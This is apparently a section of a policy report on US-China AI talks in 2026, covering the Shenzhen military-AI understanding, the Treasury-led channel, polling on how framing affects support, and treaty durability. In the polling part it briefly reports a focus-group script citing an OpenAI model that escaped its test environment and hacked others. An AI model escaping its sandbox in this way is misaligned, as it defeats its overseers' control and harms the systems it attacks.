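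Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Reuters report quotes no Chinese official on the understanding. As of November 28, neither side had explained how it would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

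Bessent described the understanding in two ways during the same interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later he said that both sides agreed no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The difference could matter if a commander ordered an attack and drones then chose their own targets, because a human would have been involved in launching the operation but not in every decision.

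The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But it seems to require a smaller role for humans, since someone who has to approve a computer's recommendation within seconds is "involved" in the decision but might not control it.

### Why the Treasury led the talks

The Treasury Department has traditionally had little to do with AI policy. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Treasury Secretary Bessent led the AI talks because they grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already put him in charge of. Bessent's Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade negotiations with the United States.

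Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see a practical reason for using the trade channel. The previous AI talks, in 2024, went through diplomatic and science officials, while the trade teams had since held several rounds of negotiations and had a stable way to communicate. The analysts also expected the change to push the AI talks toward trade issues such as export controls.

The military played a smaller part in the spring. Pete Hegseth went to Beijing in May, the first defense secretary to accompany a president to China. He talked with the Chinese defense minister at a banquet, but the two apparently held no separate meeting, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*.

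Giving the talks to the Treasury also had a legal advantage, intended or not, because the Wolf Amendment restricts the White House science office's work with China but doesn't apply to the Treasury. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, could still comment on the talks, and warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

But neither Bessent nor He Lifeng directs the people who know most about testing AI models. In the United States, much of that expertise is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models from five leading developers under voluntary arrangements. The White House forced out the center's new director in April after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested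 Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since 2024.

China's expertise is also scattered. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of universities and laboratories that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, coordinates national AI research programs, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the main internet regulator. He Lifeng could agree to share test results, but would need other powerful officials to make Chinese institutions provide them.

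American secrecy is another difficulty. A June 2026 executive order created a test to decide which models have dangerous cyber capabilities, and Asia Society notes that the test will be classified. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing therefore can't include the government's most important cyber test unless officials declassify part of it.

### A trade channel without trade law

The 2026 commitments combined all three frames to some degree. Trade officials negotiated them, they concerned security, and the planned exchange on testing methods resembled scientific cooperation. The mix made little legal difference because the commitments required so little.

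Congress's rules on trade agreements did not apply to the promise to talk about AI. The promise changes no tariff and regulates no imports, so Bessent did not need trade promotion authority to make it. The same summit produced a plan, negotiated by the same officials, to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Those cuts do need authority from Congress.

The commitments also seem to fail the State Department's test for a binding agreement. A promise to "exchange views" is too vague to enforce, and nothing in the public statements suggests that either government intended to be bound under international law. Bessent's use of the word "protocol" doesn't make the commitments binding, although some treaties are called protocols. The incident channel could become a binding commitment if the two sides signed a detailed text, since governments can make binding agreements about hotlines.

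The Shenzhen understanding comes closest to arms control, but because it is a political commitment, it avoids a dispute over Senate consent. If the United States had made a binding promise never to start a major operation without human involvement, some senators might have argued that the 1961 Arms Control and Disarmament Act required their consent. The administration could have replied that the Act covers commitments to cut or cap forces and weapons, not promises about who gives the orders.

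The channel is an early version of the hotline in clause D of the sample agreement. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing would cover a small part of the joint research in the same clause. The public record contains nothing like the cap on training compute in clause A or the inspections in clause B.

On chips, the administration moved away from clause C, which would presume approval of sales between members. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit. Bessent also told CNBC that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

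### What Congress learned and did

The administration may have had to tell Congress very little about these commitments. A channel with China for AI emergencies could well be significant enough to report under the Case-Zablocki Act. But the White House published its September fact sheet the day after the summit, so the channel was probably covered by the exemption for promptly published summit outcomes.

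Members of Congress would have a stronger claim to any later document on how the channel works, such as a memorandum on staffing and alerts, unless the Pentagon or an intelligence agency made it under its own authorities. The memorandum on military crises that China announced in September would probably be exempt for that reason.

Congress may also be unable to obtain the Shenzhen understanding, because the Act doesn't require officials to write down non-binding oral agreements. If a committee leader asked for the text of what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI, there might not be one. Members could still question Bessent at a hearing.

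Congress also made little effort to direct the talks. In *A Congress Reacting to an Executive-Led U.S.-China Relationship*, Zhang and Kim (2026) counted 67 significant bills about China between January and June 2026, few of which made much progress. They argue that Congress used to push presidents toward a harder line on China but now mostly reacts to the president, partly because Republicans control both chambers and are inclined to follow a Republican White House.

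Technology was the largest subject, with fifteen bills, while only three concerned ordinary trade. Zhang and Kim describe technology bills on subjects such as export controls, supply chains, patents and Chinese vehicles, but none on the AI dialogue. Congress has had more influence on the talks indirectly. The chip measures in the defense bill would limit what an American negotiator can offer Beijing, without regulating the dialogue itself.

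### Should the United States sign anything?

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street shortly before the Beijing summit, welcomes talks but opposes any formal agreement. It argues that treaties on technology have favored countries that leave or cheat. Japan left the naval treaty system in the 1930s and built the warships it wanted, after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street thinks AI is even harder to check because inspectors would have nothing comparable to a ship's tonnage to measure.

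The historical examples are fair but not conclusive. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so its failure does not show that inspections would fail. Supporters of clause A also think they can count training compute. R Street considers only a model's parameter count, which it rightly regards as a poor guide to ability. Compute is an imperfect measure too, but it requires chips and electricity that an inspector can look for.

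R Street also objected to the Treasury's role. It thought a finance ministry should not set technical norms for AI, and worried that trade negotiators would want commitments and numbers to show after a summit. By December that worry had not come true. The administration had signed no known limits, and R Street had itself recommended a crisis channel and talks on military AI. The objection about expertise looks stronger, because the channel was announced four months after the Beijing summit and the governments still hadn't defined "incident". Technical experts might not have done better, since the two governments may have wanted to leave the term vague.

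In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They say American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it.

Dodge and Hochberg also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins without any change an inspector could see. They would instead deny China the chips, manufacturing equipment and talent it needs for as long as the United States and its allies control them. They cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years.

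Their point about models is a good objection to an agreement that permits some uses and bans others. It is a weaker objection to clause A, because an inspector would check how much computing power went into a model and would not need to know how people used it. Their alternative also depends on tracking chips. They acknowledge that Chinese organizations have used smugglers and cloud services to get around American controls, which suggests that both a treaty and a policy of denial would need better monitoring.

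Events in 2026 gave Dodge and Hochberg some support. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that Xi called in September for AI to remain "always under human control". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. Xi's call is what Dodge and Hochberg would expect of a country trying to slow its rival, but it would also fit a sincerely worried government.

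Other details fit their account less well. The United States proposed the incident channel, and according to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators believed Washington wanted the talks because the United States was the one falling behind. China also hasn't accepted an AI limit, so it has had no chance to cheat on one.

### Exchanging information or bargaining over limits

People who favor talks disagree mainly over whether one country should accept limits in return for limits on the other. MacCarthy and Schonander think it should not, at least until the two governments trust each other more. They want technical experts to meet regularly and share what they know about a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and failures of AI in critical infrastructure. Each country would then act on whatever it found useful. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave chip exports and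 Chinese access to American models out of the talks.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, is more ambitious. McGuire thinks the United States should seek safety agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and accept "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" in return. McGuire also wants tighter export controls, and argues that they would not prevent cooperation on safety.

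The choice depends on which problem the talks are supposed to solve. A country has good reasons to stop its own models from helping terrorists, whatever its rival does, so exchanging information may be enough to address that problem. But if a safety measure would make a country lose its lead in AI, it may refuse to act unless its rival does the same. Clause A is such a measure. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach could build trust that makes a reciprocal agreement easier one day, but it could not replace that agreement.

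The 2026 commitments are much closer to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommended. The dialogue exists to exchange views, and Bessent's plans for November concerned testing methods. But MacCarthy and Schonander were too cautious about a crisis mechanism. In July they thought the analyst Paul Triolo's proposal for one with agreed red lines went beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. Two months later, the two governments agreed to an incident channel, although without the red lines.

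The Shenzhen understanding is harder for them to classify. They wrote that the talks should not aim for "even shared norms", and a rule that humans take part in military decisions sounds like a norm. But they also offered the Lima statement as a possible model for the outcome, and the Shenzhen understanding followed it closely.

McGuire's bargain had not begun by December. The governments had not announced any constraint on how either country develops AI, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. This shows that the administration was not pursuing McGuire's goal in public, though the goal may still be right. McGuire's prediction about export controls was consistent with what happened. The United States tightened chip restrictions on a Monday, and Xi still met Trump that Thursday and, by Bessent's account, agreed on military AI.

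### The Asia Society's forecast

Asia Society expected the talks to take at least one to two years. It predicted that experts would compare evaluations, diplomats and security officials would supervise, and the governments would adopt small confidence-building measures, starting with dangers that both already recognized, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It did not expect a single arms control treaty or a purely technical exchange.

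It considered the arms control frame natural for part of the agenda, because the State Department has a bureau for strategic stability and emerging technology. But it thought the frame might not work for rules on testing and releasing models, because companies have so much money at stake. Nuclear negotiators rarely had to worry about sales of the weapons they were limiting.

So far this forecast fits the events best, but it would have been hard to disprove, because a flexible mixture of technical, diplomatic and security measures could describe almost any outcome short of a treaty or a complete failure. It was also partly wrong about where the governments would start. Their most specific commitment on the use of AI concerned military decisions, and the September announcements did not include the promised protocol on nonstate actors, which was closer to the Asia Society's list.

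The Asia Society warned that a leader's endorsement without capable agencies behind it "produces a channel rather than a process". Two months after the United States and China announced a channel in September, they had not publicly said who would run it.

### Speed and durability

The trade channel was fast. The two governments went from a general promise to an agreed incident channel in about four months, and to an understanding on military AI within six. By comparison, the last renewal of the science agreement with China took sixteen months of negotiation and short extensions, even though the agreement already existed.

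The commitments came quickly in large part because Trump and Xi had planned several meetings in 2026, and aides needed results to announce at each one. The commitments also required little of either country, and Trump needed no votes in Congress. Sarah Kreps, one of the political scientists who developed the "ratification premium" model, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly in their competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult. Negotiating a compute cap at the same meetings would probably have taken much longer.

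The record on durability is worse. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but neither the dialogue nor the State Department post of the official who helped lead it survived the change of president. Asia Society blames the use of White House staff and of generalist diplomats on both sides. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials, so the conversation moved to politics and trade. On either account, the participants had built nothing that a new administration would have found hard to drop.

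The Lima statement has lasted longer, at least formally. In 2026, Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. A declaration doesn't need a budget or an office, so it can remain in place even if a new president does nothing to maintain it. But nobody outside the two governments can check whether either is following the Lima statement or the Shenzhen understanding.

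The incident channel needs people to answer it, and it also depends on the trade relationship. The current tariff truce expires in January 2027, and Trump and Xi were due to discuss its future at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent insists that competition over AI will not affect the military understanding. But Bessent and He Lifeng manage both sets of talks, and the United States suspended its technology deal with Britain, a close ally, because of a trade dispute.

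Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts in September suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". For AI, the two governments could start by signing a short memorandum that named the responsible offices, defined a serious incident, and kept the channel open if trade talks failed.

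## How voters and parties react to each frame

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could promise talks and an incident channel without a vote. A cap on training compute would need legislation, so voters and members of Congress would have more say over it. Supporters of an agreement often hope that the right framing will persuade reluctant voters, who will then persuade Congress. That hope depends on three claims. Researchers have fair evidence that wording changes opinion, mixed evidence on whether it affects Democrats and Republicans differently, and very little evidence on whether opinion changes votes in Congress.

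### Does wording change opinion?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that describes the same AI agreement as arms control to some people and as a trade deal or scientific project to others. The closest is a 2018 American survey experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants first read that analysts believed the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read one of three short news articles. In the first, a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third combined a similar warning from Stephen Hawking with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

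Only the Musk article clearly changed respondents' answers. It caused a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The Hawking article contained much the same warning but had no clear effect, so the result may have depended on who gave the warning. The official's article may have failed because even the comparison group had just read about an arms race. Many people supported both investing in military AI and cooperating with China, and answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

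A newer experiment, by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, varied what a policy does. In December 2025, they showed more than 14,000 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favored either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. Because these features were combined at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

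People chose proposals that favored safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals that favored innovation about 44 percent of the time. The proposals' other two features made roughly a quarter as much difference. The 2,012 Americans in the sample strongly preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Across all seven countries, people liked international rules more for warfare than for policing or the workplace, which slightly favors an arms control frame.

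Support also depends on the alternative that a question offers. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters on a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones. The description of the ban stayed the same, but 63 percent chose it over no regulation and only 21 percent chose it over mandatory safety measures. Clause A is stricter than this ban, because dozens of models had already passed the clause's ceiling by mid-2025. A politician who wanted to defeat clause A would therefore do better to propose ordinary safety rules than to argue for no regulation.

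Mentioning China seems to make people more hesitant about limits on AI. In a September 2026 poll question that did not mention China, 86 percent of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a Politico poll the same month, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026).

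The questions differed in other ways, so China may not explain the whole gap. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, also concluded that the threat of China leading in AI can weaken support for restrictions, though most people still preferred them. In April 2026, a majority of registered voters chose stricter AI rules even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

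Concrete examples may persuade people better than predictions. The research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second cited a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), this had a sizable effect. But the firm also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to measure effects precisely.

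Economic arguments did less well when they promised large benefits. The focus groups doubted a script that predicted rapid gains in health, food production and the economy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that harms such as job losses raise concern about AI more effectively than talk of extinction. A president who presented an AI agreement as trade policy might therefore do better to emphasize protecting workers rather than growth. The sample agreement does nothing for workers directly, though, so its supporters would have to add a provision that does or risk misleading people.

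### Do Democrats and Republicans react differently?

Party differences are small on most questions about AI safety. The table shows support for four proposals in the June 2026 survey, from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 56% | 65% |
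| Export controls on AI for adversaries | 61% | 72% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 49% |

Republicans are more favorable when a proposal concerns security, and Democrats when it concerns international cooperation. But the survey included only about 350 voters from each party, so a gap of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance. Only the difference on export controls is fairly reliable. The proposals also differ in substance, so the table doesn't show how either party would react to the same policy described differently.

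Foreign policy research offers an analogy. For *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu surveyed 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in September 2023. Participants saw either nothing or a short warning about Chinese military power, spying and trade subsidies, attributed at random to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. They then rated four policies on a five-point scale: higher military spending, less trade with China, limits on scientific exchange, and aid for companies in strategic industries.

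The warning increased average support for every policy in both parties, whoever delivered it. The effect differed significantly between the parties in only one of twelve comparisons. When the warning came from Biden, support for limiting scientific exchange rose 0.24 points more among Democrats than among Republicans, which narrowed an existing gap.

If people react to AI in the same way, a warning about China would probably increase support for keeping chips from countries outside the sample agreement, but reduce support for selling chips to China as a member. It would also make joint safety research under clause D harder to defend.

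The science frame may divide voters more than the safety polls suggest. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported an American survey in which 34 percent of Republicans and 16 percent of Democrats wanted to ban Chinese researchers from American institutions. A president could present clause D as ordinary science and still face objections to Chinese researchers taking part.

### Polls about an agreement

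Pollsters have asked about several kinds of AI agreement, and the wording makes the results hard to compare. The AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared standards, "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety". The question included supporters' arguments that AI dangers cross borders and that coordinating "with allies" would make the standards more effective, and opponents' argument that an agreement could slow American progress while China developed AI without restrictions. Support was 55 percent among Democrats, 49 percent among Republicans and 60 percent among independents. A third of Republicans were opposed.

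The question therefore described an agreement that left China free to continue, nearly the opposite of the sample agreement. Some conservative men in the Engagious focus groups worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Fear of China can be an argument for an agreement if China joins and inspectors can check what it does.

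In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters about a deal with China (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). The group began its question by suggesting that Trump could negotiate with China in person and "force them to agree to American rules". The rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that "America, not China, sets the global standard". The deal was favored by 77 percent and opposed by 9 percent, and 14 percent were unsure.

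The question's wording included a negotiator popular among Republicans and a promise of victory, but no downside for the United States. *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* (Rocco), the organization's own announcement, described the result more mildly as support for Trump negotiating "a set of rules on AI with China", leaving out the part about forcing China to accept American rules. The poll shows that Republican voters don't object in principle to Trump making an AI deal with China. It doesn't show whether they would accept clause A, which puts American companies under the same ceiling as Chinese ones. The pollster didn't ask Democrats.

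The best polling evidence of public support for a treaty concerns weapons. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave people arguments for and against a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and create an international agency to enforce the ban. Afterward, 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats favored it. Overall support was 74 percent, down from 81 percent in 2024. These voters had a clear idea of what the treaty would prohibit. A limit on computing power is more abstract and would also affect products people use every day.

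### Do party leaders matter more than wording?

An agreement's wording may matter less than who supports it. Yeung and Xu recount that many political scientists have found that voters take positions from their party's leaders and can move the opposite way when the other party's leader speaks. In a 2019 experiment by the political scientist Rachel Myrick, a warning about China seemed to divide the parties further when it came from the Trump administration. Yeung and Xu found no such effect four years later, and suggest that by then both parties largely agreed about China. Their experiment tested what happens when both leaders give the same warning, so it doesn't show how voters would react if Trump supported an AI agreement and leading Democrats opposed it, or the reverse.

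Trump has both supported and opposed limits on AI. In a Fox News interview in the spring of 2026, he supported some safeguards to stop uncontrolled AI agents from damaging the financial system. In mid-September he played down concerns about AI and argued that the United States had to beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). The following week he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Two days later he agreed to the AI dialogue with Xi, and in November he accepted minimum guardrails but ruled out strong regulation.

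These statements can be partly reconciled. Trump consistently describes AI as a race and dislikes international control, but he has been willing to make limited arrangements with Xi himself. An agreement he could present as his own deal would fit this pattern better than one with a new international agency. The sample agreement would be hard to present that way because its technical staff and inspectors would work for a coalition of states.

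Many Republican voters approve of Trump but have not adopted his views on AI. In a mid-September survey of 1,007 likely voters reported in *Trump and AI* (2026), 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent weren't sure about it. Asked about their own priorities, 73 percent put safety first and 18 percent put innovation first. The large undecided group suggests that many Republicans could still follow a clear endorsement from Trump.

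Some evidence also suggests that the message matters when both messengers come from the Trump administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Republicans to choose between a line from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser ("We've got to let the private sector cook"), and one from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ("We're going to make sure that things stay safe"). They preferred Bessent's line, 71 percent to 12. The question presented the choice as one about overseeing "Big Tech", which probably helped Bessent.

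Democratic voters might react differently to an agreement with Trump's name on it, since only 4 percent of them approved of his AI policy in the September survey. Still, neither party has a clear position on AI for its voters to follow. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 22 percent of both Democrats and Republicans thought she would have done about the same on AI regulation. Democrats and Republicans disagreed less on this than on the other issues in the survey. If party leaders take firmer, opposing positions, their voters could quickly become more divided.

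### What politicians have proposed

Democrats in Congress have used the arms control frame. On September 23, 2026, the day before Xi met Trump in Washington, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to the president. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, to help prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons.

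The senators compared the task to nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union, when the two rivals agreed on ways to verify compliance. They wanted technical work on similar methods for AI, which is the purpose of clause B. They did not want American safety rules to wait for an agreement. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, similarly asked for "basic inspections and safety standards".

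No Republican signed the senators' letter, and its seventeen signers are far short of the 67 votes a treaty would need if every senator voted. But the letter gives Trump some reason to expect Democratic votes for an agreement he negotiated. Democrats could support one without relaxing chip controls. Elizabeth Warren signed the letter and also supports the chip bills, while Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Trump at the same time to restrict China's access to American chips. The agreement could lose some of these Democratic votes because Clause C presumes approval for sales to members.

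Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas began with domestic law. Their bill, unveiled on the day of the letter, would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. It would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

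People who broke the restrictions in a proposed U.S. ban on AI "superintelligence" could face up to 20 years in prison. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison makes the bill's arms control frame clear, but it would not settle whether an AI model is an "armament" under the 1961 Arms Control and Disarmament Act.

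Unlike the sample agreement, the bill would create a law that American companies must obey. It would also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without such an agreement. Their objection is strongest if Chinese developers are close behind. An American law could delay its limits until China accepted equivalent ones, but Beijing could then block them by refusing.

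Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, wrote a Washington Examiner opinion article aimed at conservatives, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*. His complaint about "reckless competition" is close to the Democratic senators' argument, but he appealed to Trump's reputation as a dealmaker and urged him to secure a strong agreement with Xi. He did not endorse the Sanders and Casar bill, saying a more measured approach was needed. Conservatives who favor a treaty may therefore still oppose the domestic law that clause A would need.

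### Does opinion change votes in Congress?

Members of Congress have strong reasons to notice public concern about AI, but that concern has not produced an agreement or a limit on training. In October 2026 most voters thought neither Congress nor the Trump administration was taking AI risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). This wide gap suggests that public opinion does not directly determine how members vote.

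Two episodes are consistent with the idea that public opinion influences Congress, though neither proves it. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, describes how the first version of Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill would have penalized states that regulated AI. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The provision was unpopular, but state officials of both parties had also lobbied against it. The large committee majorities for chip restrictions in 2026 also match public support for export controls, but members had security reasons to vote that way regardless of public opinion.

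Politicians may also be more divided than their voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found, in surveys from 2022 and 2023, that Republican officials were less supportive of AI regulation than Democratic ones. Local officials don't vote on treaties, and their opinions may have changed since. But many members of Congress belong to the same parties, so a poll showing that Republican voters support a safety rule is weak evidence that Republican senators would support it.

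Senators probably care more about whether anyone will vote for or against them because of AI, but few of these polls measured that. In the June survey, 74 percent of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* predicted growing pressure on lawmakers, based on a large July survey in contested districts and states. That pressure would more naturally lead to a domestic safety agency or testing rules, which the surveys covered, than to a treaty with China.

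Senators' votes would also depend on whether they trusted the president, as in Kreps and colleagues' model of nuclear treaties. A well-chosen frame might make it safer for a senator to follow a hawkish president, but it would not resolve doubts about inspections.

### Frames that alarm someone else

National security arguments can win Republican support for chip controls, but companies have used the same arguments against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives examples from the companies' advice to the White House on its AI plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google described a global competition that policy would decide. Once officials believe that the country's survival depends on American leadership, they are likely to see any rule that slows an American company as dangerous. A president who used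 this language to win support for clause C could make clause A harder to pass.

Pew Research Center (2026) found that more Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is. 17 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats said the United States was ahead. People who think their country is behind may not want to slow down, but they may see more benefit in an agreement that limits China. Trump's claim that America leads "by a lot" could make people who believe it more willing to slow down but less interested in limiting China.

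The message that tested best with Republicans would be the worst one to use in Beijing, because Chinese leaders would find it hard to sign an agreement that an American president had described as forcing them to accept American rules. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race is changing how officials and the public in both countries understand their relationship. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators who took the American request for talks as a sign of weakness pointed to China's new AI partnerships with 28 other countries.

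Governments often describe an agreement differently at home and abroad, as the United States and China did after their summits in 2026. This works when the commitments are vague, but clause A would set the same number for both countries, and clause B would let Chinese inspectors into American data centers. A president who had promised a one-sided victory would have to explain both clauses to the people who had believed that promise.

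## How the cases compare on durability and political support

An AI agreement needs enough political support to take effect, and then it has to last. Some agreements take effect unless Congress blocks them, so support doesn't always mean winning a vote. Durability in law is how hard it is for a later president or Congress to leave or undo a commitment, and durability in practice is how long the parties keep to it.

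A commitment can last even when it is weak in law. In the fall of 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev separately announced cuts to their short-range nuclear weapons. They signed no agreement on these cuts, and neither side could inspect the other. Ladha's *Whither the Treaty?* cites estimates that the American stockpile still fell from at least 5,000 weapons to under 2,000 by 2001, and the Russian one from at least 12,000 to under 4,000. The ABM Treaty was much stronger in law, with no end date and the consent of 88 senators, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

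### Do treaties outlast executive agreements?

The best-known statistical evidence comes from Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), which uses a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. It covers 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012, about 5 percent of them Article II treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as over when the State Department dropped it from its annual list of treaties in force.

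The main model estimates the risk that an agreement of age t will end:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βT + controls)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age, and T is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. A negative β means treaties are less likely to end. When presidents had weak support in the Senate, β was −1.315, so a treaty's risk of ending at any given time was about 27 percent of a similar executive agreement's. With stronger support, the figure was about 31 percent.

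A typical treaty from 1982 had a 15 percent chance of ending by 2012, while a typical executive agreement had a 50 percent chance. This difference remained after Nyarko controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and the balance of parties in the Senate.

The main problem is that presidents choose the form. If they use treaties for the promises they most want to keep, those promises might have lasted just as long in another form. Nyarko offers a similar explanation, that a president who goes to the trouble of winning 67 Senate votes shows other countries that the commitment is serious. If so, a treaty's durability comes partly from the president's commitment, and a president who used a treaty reluctantly might not get the same result.

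Critics also question what the study measures. An agreement leaves the list if the United States or another country withdraws, if it expires, or if a new agreement replaces it. Swaine adds in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that an agreement can stay on the list long after it has stopped mattering.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko didn't control for how long the parties meant an agreement to last. In a sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. The United States and Taiwan, for example, made four agreements on food sales between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count a series like this as repeated failures, although the cooperation continued.

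Koremenos argues that fixed terms work best when the parties can't predict how an agreement's burdens and benefits will change. Parties to clause A of the sample agreement, which caps training compute, would be in that position. A five-year cap that governments renewed twice would look short-lived in Nyarko's data but could be a success.

The study also provides little evidence about the most likely alternative to a treaty for clause A, an agreement that both houses approve after the president signs it. Congress has approved very few agreements this way. Most executive agreements rest on statutes that gave the president authority in advance, and Nyarko couldn't separate these agreements from sole executive agreements. Treaties still lasted longer when Nyarko removed the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements, assuming that these were all sole executive agreements.

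### The Iran deal

The Iran nuclear deal was a security agreement that Congress never approved. In July 2015 the United States and five other powers agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear program. The Obama administration treated the deal as a political commitment, so no law prevented a later president from leaving it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) explains.

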